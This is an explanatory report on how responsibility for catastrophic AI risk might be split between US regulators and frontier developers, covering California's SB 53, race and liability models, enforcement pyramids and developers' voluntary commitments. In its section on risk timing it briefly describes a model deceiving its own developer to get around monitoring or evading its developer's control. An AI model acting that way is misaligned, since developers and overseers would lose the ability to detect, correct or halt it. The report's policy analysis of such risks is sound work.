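# Dividing responsibility for AI risk between regulators and developers

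## What has to be done about AI risk, and who is able to do it?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the people who run those companies think such models could help someone kill a great many people, or could escape human control. Only the companies can do some of the work of lowering that risk, because they hold the models and understand them best. Other work requires a state's power to compel companies to act, punish them or stop them. Politicians, companies and researchers have argued since 2023 over who should do what. As of December 2026, the United States, where most of these companies are based, has no federal statute that settles the question.

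The usual name for such a company is frontier developer. Legislators identify frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The legislature conceded in the act that smaller models may pose catastrophic risk in future.

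### What counts as a catastrophe, and when one could happen

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large economic damage, either because people misuse a model or because a model acts outside human control. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

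Other definitions are broader. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, finds similarly high thresholds in all the current American state bills, while the European Union also counts large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. IISD's summary of the report, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists cyber, biological and chemical attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Catastrophic risk in the American sense covers roughly the most extreme risks in those two categories.

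Nobody knows how likely any of this is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His figure is a guess, and it probably covers more kinds of bad outcome than the statute does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based body whose contributors include Chinese developers and Western academics, treats crime, disinformation and damage to critical systems as more pressing today. It also says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood, and gives this as a reason to assess the risk in advance.

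The danger can begin well before a model goes on sale. Training gives a model its capabilities and habits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers then use the model internally to write code and help build its successors, and it may already be able to do harm at this stage. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The model can also be stolen. Someone who copies its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, can run it without the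 developer's safeguards.

Once a model is released, some people will try to misuse it. People will also connect it to other software, modify it where they can, and find weaknesses that the testers missed. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that the risk of harm builds up late in the sequence from development to use, while the chances to prevent it come mostly early. This is awkward for governments because the early stages happen inside the developer, where officials see only what the developer chooses to show them or is legally required to.

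### Seven tasks and who can do them

The World Internet Conference report recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's real control over models, access to information and ability to respond. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out motive, and a party that is well able to do a task may have little reason to do it. The table below applies these three criteria, along with motive, to the United States in late 2026. The entries are judgements, and the last column is the most open to argument.

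| Task | Knowledge | Access | Legal power | Incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Split: developers know the models, governments know more about the threats | Developers hold most of the evidence | Government | Government, unevenly; developers bear the cost of caution and only part of the harm |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Mostly developers; government for secret weapons knowledge | Developers, who may let others in | Government could compel tests and mostly hasn't | Mixed for developers, who want to know but also want to release |
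| Securing model weights | Developers; intelligence agencies know the attackers | Developers | Government can set duties and prosecute thieves | Strong on both sides |
| Building safeguards | Developers | Developers | Government can require safeguards but cannot build them | Mixed for developers: reputation against cost and delay |
| Reporting incidents | Developers, often alone at first | Developers hold the logs | Government | Weak for developers, strong for government |
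| Halting a model | Developers know how; either side may see the reason | Developers and the cloud companies that host them | Developers over their own models; government in limited circumstances | Weak for a developer with rivals; mixed for government |
| Compensating victims | Victims know the harm, developers the cause | Developers hold the records | Courts and legislatures | Strong for victims, weak for developers |

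Developers now decide how much risk is acceptable mostly through safety frameworks, published documents in which each developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will then apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them set the thresholds. Their leaders don't seem comfortable with that as a permanent answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet the essay he published that day with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, relies on standards that developers would agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI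 propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

The federal government relies on developers' consent to test their models. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Private outsiders can do some of the same work. An independent auditor checks whether a developer's safety claims and controls hold. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing access to the developer, similar to an employee's. Both narrow the gap in knowledge without giving the state new power, but they also need the developer's consent unless a law requires the developer to give them access.

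Weight security looks like the task where developers' interests best match the public's, since the weights are a developer's most valuable asset. But Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), an article in a Greek trade outlet. So a strong incentive doesn't guarantee that security improves as fast as the models do.

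In incident reporting, the developer is the first to learn that something has gone wrong, but a report may drive away customers or bring a lawsuit. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to detect breaches through media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that opposes the law as a national model, so it has reason to stress the weak points, but this one is hard to dispute because SB 53 makes the developer itself file the report. Few governments are ready to do better. A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries found that most were relatively well supplied with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

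A developer can easily halt a model while it runs on machines the developer controls, but once copies of the weights are outside its control, halting the model may be impossible for anyone. Governments already have some power here, though it is improvised. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the government's motives are mixed. Associated Press describes President Donald Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the stock market.

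Compensation is mostly left to the courts through tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongly harmed them. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposal, companies would stay liable even if they had complied with new safety rules. Voluntary commitments can also matter in court. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that they can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed them. But compensation is a poor remedy for mass death, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

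Mengesha gives the general reason for the weak entries in the incentive column. A company that slows down or keeps spare capacity for emergencies bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Amodei replies that reputation creates an opposing incentive, because recruits choose the more responsible employer and rivals then copy it. His experience of hiring offers some support for this, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is when safety gets expensive.

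### From self-regulation to licensing

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it can lead to a fine, an order or a lawsuit. Many arrangements combine the two, and they differ mainly in who writes the rules and who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | How it splits the tasks | A near example |
| --- | --- | --- |
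| Pure self-regulation | Developers set limits, test, report and halt as they see fit; courts handle compensation | The standards among developers that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 |
| Voluntary commitments to a government | Developers do the work and promise it in public; officials can press them but not punish them | The White House Accord of September 2026 |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry body makes and enforces rules for its members; a public authority supervises the body | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers |
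| Co-regulation | Companies write or run part of the rules; a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, roughly |
| Management-based regulation | The law obliges each developer to make and follow its own risk plan; the developer picks the safeguards and the state punishes breaches | SB 53 |
| Prescriptive rules | Legislators or an agency fix the safeguards or limits; developers carry them out | Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors |
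| Licensing | A developer needs official permission to train or release, so the state decides what risk is acceptable and can halt a model | The licensing that OpenAI advocated in 2023 |

Some politicians want to go further than licensing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

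American states have so far adopted a mild form of management-based regulation. A California Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This pattern alone doesn't show whether legislators learned from the people who know the technology or whether the result is regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain.

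Another worry is that voluntary commitments reduce demand for binding rules, an effect called displacement. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and an accord with auditors and deadlines could make a statute seem less urgent. It could also lay the groundwork for one; the Associated Press notes that the Accord did not rule out future regulation.

The United States must also decide whether the federal government or the states will act. The technology industry has sought federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, so that it has one rulebook instead of many. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits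 and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is now reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Timeline

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- May and June 2024: Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the EU enacts its AI Act.
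- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety. It takes effect in January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law, and Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
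- June 2026: After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model able to find software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House considers mandatory review before release and settles on a voluntary scheme.
- September 2026: The heads of six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits.
- December 2026: The signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Democrats prepare to take control of Congress in January, with no consensus yet on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override the states.

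## Why might neither developers nor regulators be enough alone?

A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard but may get back only a small part of what the safeguard saves. Suppose that a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage and has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, and that a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The expected saving is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year, so the safeguard would leave society $3 billion a year better off.

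The developer can lose no more than it has. If that is $500 billion, the safeguard saves it 0.1% of that, or $0.5 billion, so a developer that cares only about money won't spend $2 billion on it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion to lose. More generally, if such a developer bears a tenth of the harm, it will turn down any safeguard that prevents less than ten times its cost in harm.

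The $500 billion figure is generous for many companies. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, and thought a sudden liability of just $20 billion could plausibly bankrupt several of the AI startups. The leading startups have grown a lot since then, but none of them is anywhere near able to pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

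The example has two problems. It depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the safeguard cut the yearly chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save society $0.5 billion, and society should turn it down too. The example also assumes that the company has nothing to lose but its current assets. The people who run a developer would have to live through the disaster like everyone else, and they care about future profits and many other things. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He concludes that inability to pay probably isn't the main thing distorting their decisions, and gives more weight to the race for market share.

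### What a regulator doesn't know

Ordering the developer to buy the safeguard only works if the government knows which safeguard to order. Suppose there are several candidates, each costing $2 billion, and only one works, with a benefit of $5 billion. If the regulator picks the right one 30% of the time, the expected benefit is $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost and therefore worse than doing nothing. The regulator would have to be right 40% of the time to break even.

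Now suppose the developer, which knows its own model, proposes the safeguard. The regulator checks the proposal and compels the developer to carry it out, at an extra cost of $0.5 billion.

| Who decides | Expected harm avoided | Cost | Net gain to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer alone (buys nothing) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Regulator alone | $1.5bn | $2bn | −$0.5bn |
| Developer proposes, regulator verifies and compels | $5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |

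A regulator working alone would have to be right 90% of the time to do as well. But the last row is based on the assumption that the checked proposal is always the right one, and the developer would rather propose something cheap that looks good. If the safeguards that passed the check worked only half the time, the gain would disappear. So the argument depends on checking a safeguard being much easier than choosing one, which is often true in engineering but less clear for AI, where people still disagree about how to measure the dangerous properties.

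Technical rules can go out of date quickly, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) show in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models based on how much computation was used to train them. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it computes after a user asks it a question. The bill's threshold did not count this later computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, though it could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend enough on AI, regardless of their models' technical features. They also think the main job of regulation for now may be to gather evidence, because so much about the risks is uncertain and disputed.

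A regulator can also put a safety requirement on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak requirement only on the second company can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all, presumably because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second. Requirements on both companies can avoid this.

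### The race

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers may cut corners even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Wildeford explains this in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* using the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose developers A and B each choose whether to go fast or be careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

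If someone detects a fast developer with probability p and imposes a penalty f, the average penalty for going fast is pf. Being careful is then better against a careful rival when 3 > 4 − pf, and against a fast rival when 0 > 1 − pf. Both conditions require pf to be greater than 1. The next table shows A's payoffs with a penalty of 2.

| | A is careful | A is fast, p = 0.2 | A is fast, p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
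| B is careful | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| B is fast | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

A still goes fast when the chance of detection is 20%, but the same penalty makes A careful when the chance is 80%. The deterrent is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so even perfect transparency achieves nothing without a penalty, and even a huge penalty achieves nothing if nobody can detect the violation.

To deter a fast developer, the penalty must exceed 1.25 when p = 0.8 and 5 when p = 0.2. A penalty of 5 is more than the 4 that a developer gets by winning the race outright. A government might not dare to impose a penalty that large, and the developer might not be able to pay it. Better detection may therefore be the only practical deterrent.

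*Trust or Check?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more elaborate model where users and developers interact repeatedly. In this model, stronger punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, while under weak enforcement unsafe developers persist and can even take over.

A penalty could come from the other developer instead of a government. If the two developers play repeatedly and can see each other's past moves, each can threaten to go fast forever after the other's first betrayal. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to deter betrayal as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting developers police one another, but it fails if one of them expects to win so decisively that there won't be another round.

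The payoffs also matter a great deal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, criticises most of it for assuming a winner-takes-all race, when several AI systems might well coexist. Suppose a careful developer with a fast rival gets 2 instead of 0, because second place is still profitable. It then does better by staying careful than by going fast, which would get it 1, though it still has an incentive to go fast when its rival is careful.

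A penalty also has to apply to both players. If B is in a country that doesn't punish fast development, B develops fast, while A stays careful and gets 0. A's government may then regret the penalty, even though it kept A careful as intended.

### Safety rules and liability together

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how a government might use both safety rules and lawsuits to reduce risk. In his model, each party spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs from party to party. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

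Under liability alone, each party knows its own h but doesn't expect to pay all of it, because victims sue only with probability q and the party can't pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), and spends too little whenever q is below 1 or y is below h. For example, the developer with $500 billion to lose from a $5 trillion disaster spends too little even with q = 1, because y is a tenth of h.

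Under regulation alone, no party can avoid taking the required level of care. But the regulator knows only how risk is distributed across the parties, not how much each one poses, so it has to set one standard for all. The best single standard suits the party with average risk. Safer parties then take more care than is worthwhile, and more dangerous ones take too little.

Shavell's main result concerns a system in which every party must meet a safety standard and is still liable for harm. The more dangerous parties then go beyond the standard because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, which wastes less of the safer parties' money.

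The 1983 working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives an example in which possible harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard when used together | Parties the standard affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
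| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them; liability adds nothing |

In the last row, where parties expect to pay only a small enough share of the harm, regulation alone does as well as regulation and lawsuits together. This contradicts the view, sometimes attributed to Shavell, that combining them is always best. A developer facing a $5 trillion disaster is in much the same position as the parties in that row. The model therefore supports combining regulation and lawsuits for accidents that developers could pay for, but it comes close to supporting regulation alone for the very worst accidents.

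But the regulator in Shavell's model knows much more than an AI regulator does. It knows exactly how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident, but not how much harm each party could cause. An AI regulator may not even know which kinds of care work. This gap in knowledge is the reason to involve developers in preventing the worst disasters, whereas Shavell's model gives a different one.

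In an extension of the model, the regulator also has private knowledge, as a government might have secret intelligence about weapons. Part of the harm is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and only the regulator knows which. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $0, $70 or $81 respectively. The regulator should demand more when it knows the danger is greater than developers think, and nothing when developers overestimate it. This assumes that the regulator can't tell developers what it knows, but a government could probably share some of its intelligence with a few employees who have security clearance.

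The model leaves out the cost of running each system. Inspectors have to be paid every year, whereas courts cost money only after someone gets hurt. Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), adds this cost to three other considerations: who knows more, whether the responsible party can pay, and whether victims will sue. For a catastrophe, a developer's limited ability to pay favours regulation, and so does the chance of a lawsuit if victims can't trace the harm to a particular AI model. Developers' knowledge mostly favours liability, which leaves the choice of safeguards to them.

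### The enforcement pyramid

In the race game, f is the penalty a developer actually expects, which may be far below the one written in the law. Ayres and Braithwaite observed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that many agencies have only one effective power, such as revoking a licence, which is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offences. A television station knows that the regulator won't take it off the air for a minor breach, so the threat doesn't deter minor breaches.

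Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of penalties. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid, because the company can see that if it resists, the next step is mild enough that the regulator will take it. The regulator returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Without escalation, a company can often save money by refusing at first and negotiating later.

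Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. The second level is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and a public authority ratifies them, then enforces them if the company doesn't. California's SB 53 resembles this, except that no public authority ratifies the rules.

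The pyramid may also help regulators learn what they don't know. Braithwaite saw coal mine safety directors take inspectors aside to tell them about a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. The directors said head office would find the money if the inspector insisted on the repair. Ayres and Braithwaite write that people tell little to an inspector who arrives as a tough law enforcer and much more to a friendly one. People also have more reason to talk if the agency does sometimes punish. A safety team inside an AI developer could use an inspector in the same way.

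The evidence in the book is modest. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, which fits the theory. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data couldn't show which agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies that he considers evidence that the approach works, but it isn't a neutral review because he is one of the theory's inventors.

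The approach also depends on the regulator noticing the breach. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what the pyramid and its rivals offer agencies that struggle to detect breaches and deploy their staff. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation succeeds only if the regulator has built a lasting ability to align the law with what the people it regulates think is right.

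Time is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Moving up the enforcement pyramid from warnings to severe penalties can take months or years, so the harm from a company's first few offences has to be tolerable. That works for a coal mine with poor ventilation, but a regulator that is still sending warning letters when someone steals a dangerous model's weights has already failed. A sensible pyramid for AI would therefore start with severe penalties for a few kinds of breach and keep warnings for minor ones such as late paperwork.

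The US federal government has few intermediate penalties that Congress designed to address AI risk, which leaves a gap between voluntary testing and the export controls it used in June 2026.

### Commitments that developers can choose but not break

Both Shavell's standard and the pyramid start with duties that apply to everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2021) examines what happens if developers can instead choose whether to be bound. It builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019), in which two developers compete for a large prize and each develops safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The model is evolutionary, so developers tend to copy whichever strategy has brought the largest gains, and it is used to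 study which strategy spreads.

Suppose, as a simplification, that unsafe development is s times as fast, a disaster happens with probability r, and only the prize matters much. Two unsafe developers then get s(1 − r) times as much as two safe ones, so both do better by being safe only when r is above 1 − 1/s. But safe development spreads by itself only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

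If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk r are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any help. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all be better off being careful. Below 33%, they are better off going fast. A rule that punishes all unsafe development helps in the middle range but does harm below 33% by suppressing useful speed. Han and co-authors call this over-regulation, and a regulator that doesn't know r can't tell whether it is over-regulating.

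Han and co-authors propose letting developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. A developer that breaks the agreement faces a penalty from the other developer or from an institution. Signing is attractive when the race hurts everyone, because it also binds the rival, and developers can decline when speed is better for all. The researchers find that this gives good social outcomes in all the cases they consider, as long as the race is short.

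This is an elegant way around the regulator's ignorance, but it doesn't transfer well to catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the risk-taker's own benefits, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Once a disaster can kill people who have no part in the race, the range in which speed is best shrinks to almost nothing, and a developer that declines to sign is the one to worry about. Han and colleagues were aware of the distinction, since their 2019 supporting material has a section on personal and collective risks. Another limitation is that the race in the 2021 paper has only two players, although the 2019 material extends the earlier model to more.

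The commitments are voluntary in the sense that developers can choose whether to make them. The version published in 2022 describes them as binding, backed by sanctions, and closer to regulation enforced by law than to the usual kind of soft law. The model therefore provides no support for unenforceable promises like those in the White House Accord.

### The case that reputation, customers and courts are enough

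Some people doubt that new rules are needed. AI companies sell to customers who don't want dangerous products, they depend on their reputations, and they are already subject to the law. Wildeford sets out this case, though he thinks stronger measures will soon be necessary. He gives the example of a political consultant who used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. The Federal Communications Commission used a 1991 law to fine him $6 million. Wildeford also points out that rules written in anticipation of harm can cause harm themselves. Environmental review in the United States, for example, has held up clean energy projects for years.

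In terms of the race game, the claim is that the market and the courts already make pf greater than 1. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) examines when bad publicity could do this without government involvement. In its simulations, media coverage can push self-interested developers towards safe products, but not if the coverage is too unreliable, following it is too burdensome for users, or safety is too expensive.

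These conditions plausibly hold for ordinary product failures. If a model gives customers wrong answers, they notice and leave. Trout agrees that markets discipline companies fairly well when the harm is small and falls on the people who buy the product, but he thinks markets do much worse when a catastrophe hits outsiders. A customer may be very happy with a model that also helps a stranger make a weapon. The evidence that would damage the developer's reputation may also stay inside the company until the disaster happens.

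Reputation and lawsuits also work by punishing the first failure to prevent the next, so they depend on society being able to survive the first. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law.

Some proposals would repair liability so that it covers catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would have courts add punitive damages to small accidents that could easily have been enormous, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they are still solvent. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that this would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would send developers a noisy signal, because juries would have to estimate how the small accident relates to the large one. He would instead have the government insure such risks and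 charge premiums that reflect the danger. He admits that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed another remedy, modeled on the nuclear power industry. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they weren't at fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. An insurer might do a lot of good by inspecting developers and sharing what it learns. But Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. In the example at the start of this section, the $2 billion safeguard would save an insurer with that much at stake only $20 million a year, so the insurer wouldn't require it. This mostly private solution would also need legislation, because Trout expects the kind of insurer he has in mind to appear only if insurance is compulsory.

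Relying on markets and courts therefore makes sense only if AI's harms are ones that developers can pay for, that victims can trace, and that show up first in small accidents. Someone who expects AI to fail only in those ways can reasonably favor this approach.

### The case against letting developers write any rules

The opposite view is that a company that profits from a dangerous product shouldn't help write the rules for it. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, makes the milder argument that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest and that self-regulation won't ensure this. The stronger argument is that even enforced self-regulation is a mistake, because developers will write lenient rules, they control most of the evidence about whether the rules work, and a regulator that depends on them for information may end up serving them (regulatory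 capture).

In the safeguard example, this view depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers can disguise useless safeguards so well that fewer than half of the approved ones work, which makes the arrangement in which they propose and the regulator checks worse than nothing. The second is that the regulator would be right more than 40% of the time if it chose alone, as it must be to do better. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because a regulator that can't recognise a working safeguard when shown one isn't likely to find one unaided. The view becomes more plausible if the government can hire enough experts, or get them from universities and independent laboratories, to choose without the developers' help.

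Regulation needs a regulator that wants to do the job well. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models the interactions between users, developers, regulators and commentators. In this model, regulators pay for thorough audits themselves and benefit when more people use AI, for instance through taxes on sales. Such a regulator has its own reason to be lenient with developers, even if they are excluded from the rule-making.

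A government can ban a certain kind of training without knowing which safeguards would make it safe. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends almost entirely on the size of the risk. In the example, a ban that removed the 0.2% yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster would be worth $10 billion a year, and the technology's lost benefits could easily be larger. If the yearly chance were 5%, the same ban would be worth $250 billion a year.

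## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

The leading AI developers have kept most of the voluntary promises that required little sacrifice. They have a worse record on those that required more, and four of them have weakened or dropped the one that required the most, the promise to stop. Yet in the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training runs, and Anthropic did so nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

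### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July text covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that signed had no obligations until it built such a model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's best existing one.

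Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to staff who need it. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of the 480, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

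The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The table gives the scores, in percent, for four frontier developers and for all 16 companies.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | All 16 |
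| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 55 |
| Sharing information | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
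| Protecting model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 17 or 23 |

The paper gives two averages for weight protection because Palantir, a data company, has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the tables.

The overall average is a bit unfair to the frontier developers because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which had less reason to take many of the promised steps. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%. But the pattern within the scores isn't encouraging. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps to market them, while only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk on the White House's list, and only those two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The score for labelling was high partly because companies whose models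 don't make audio or images got the points automatically.

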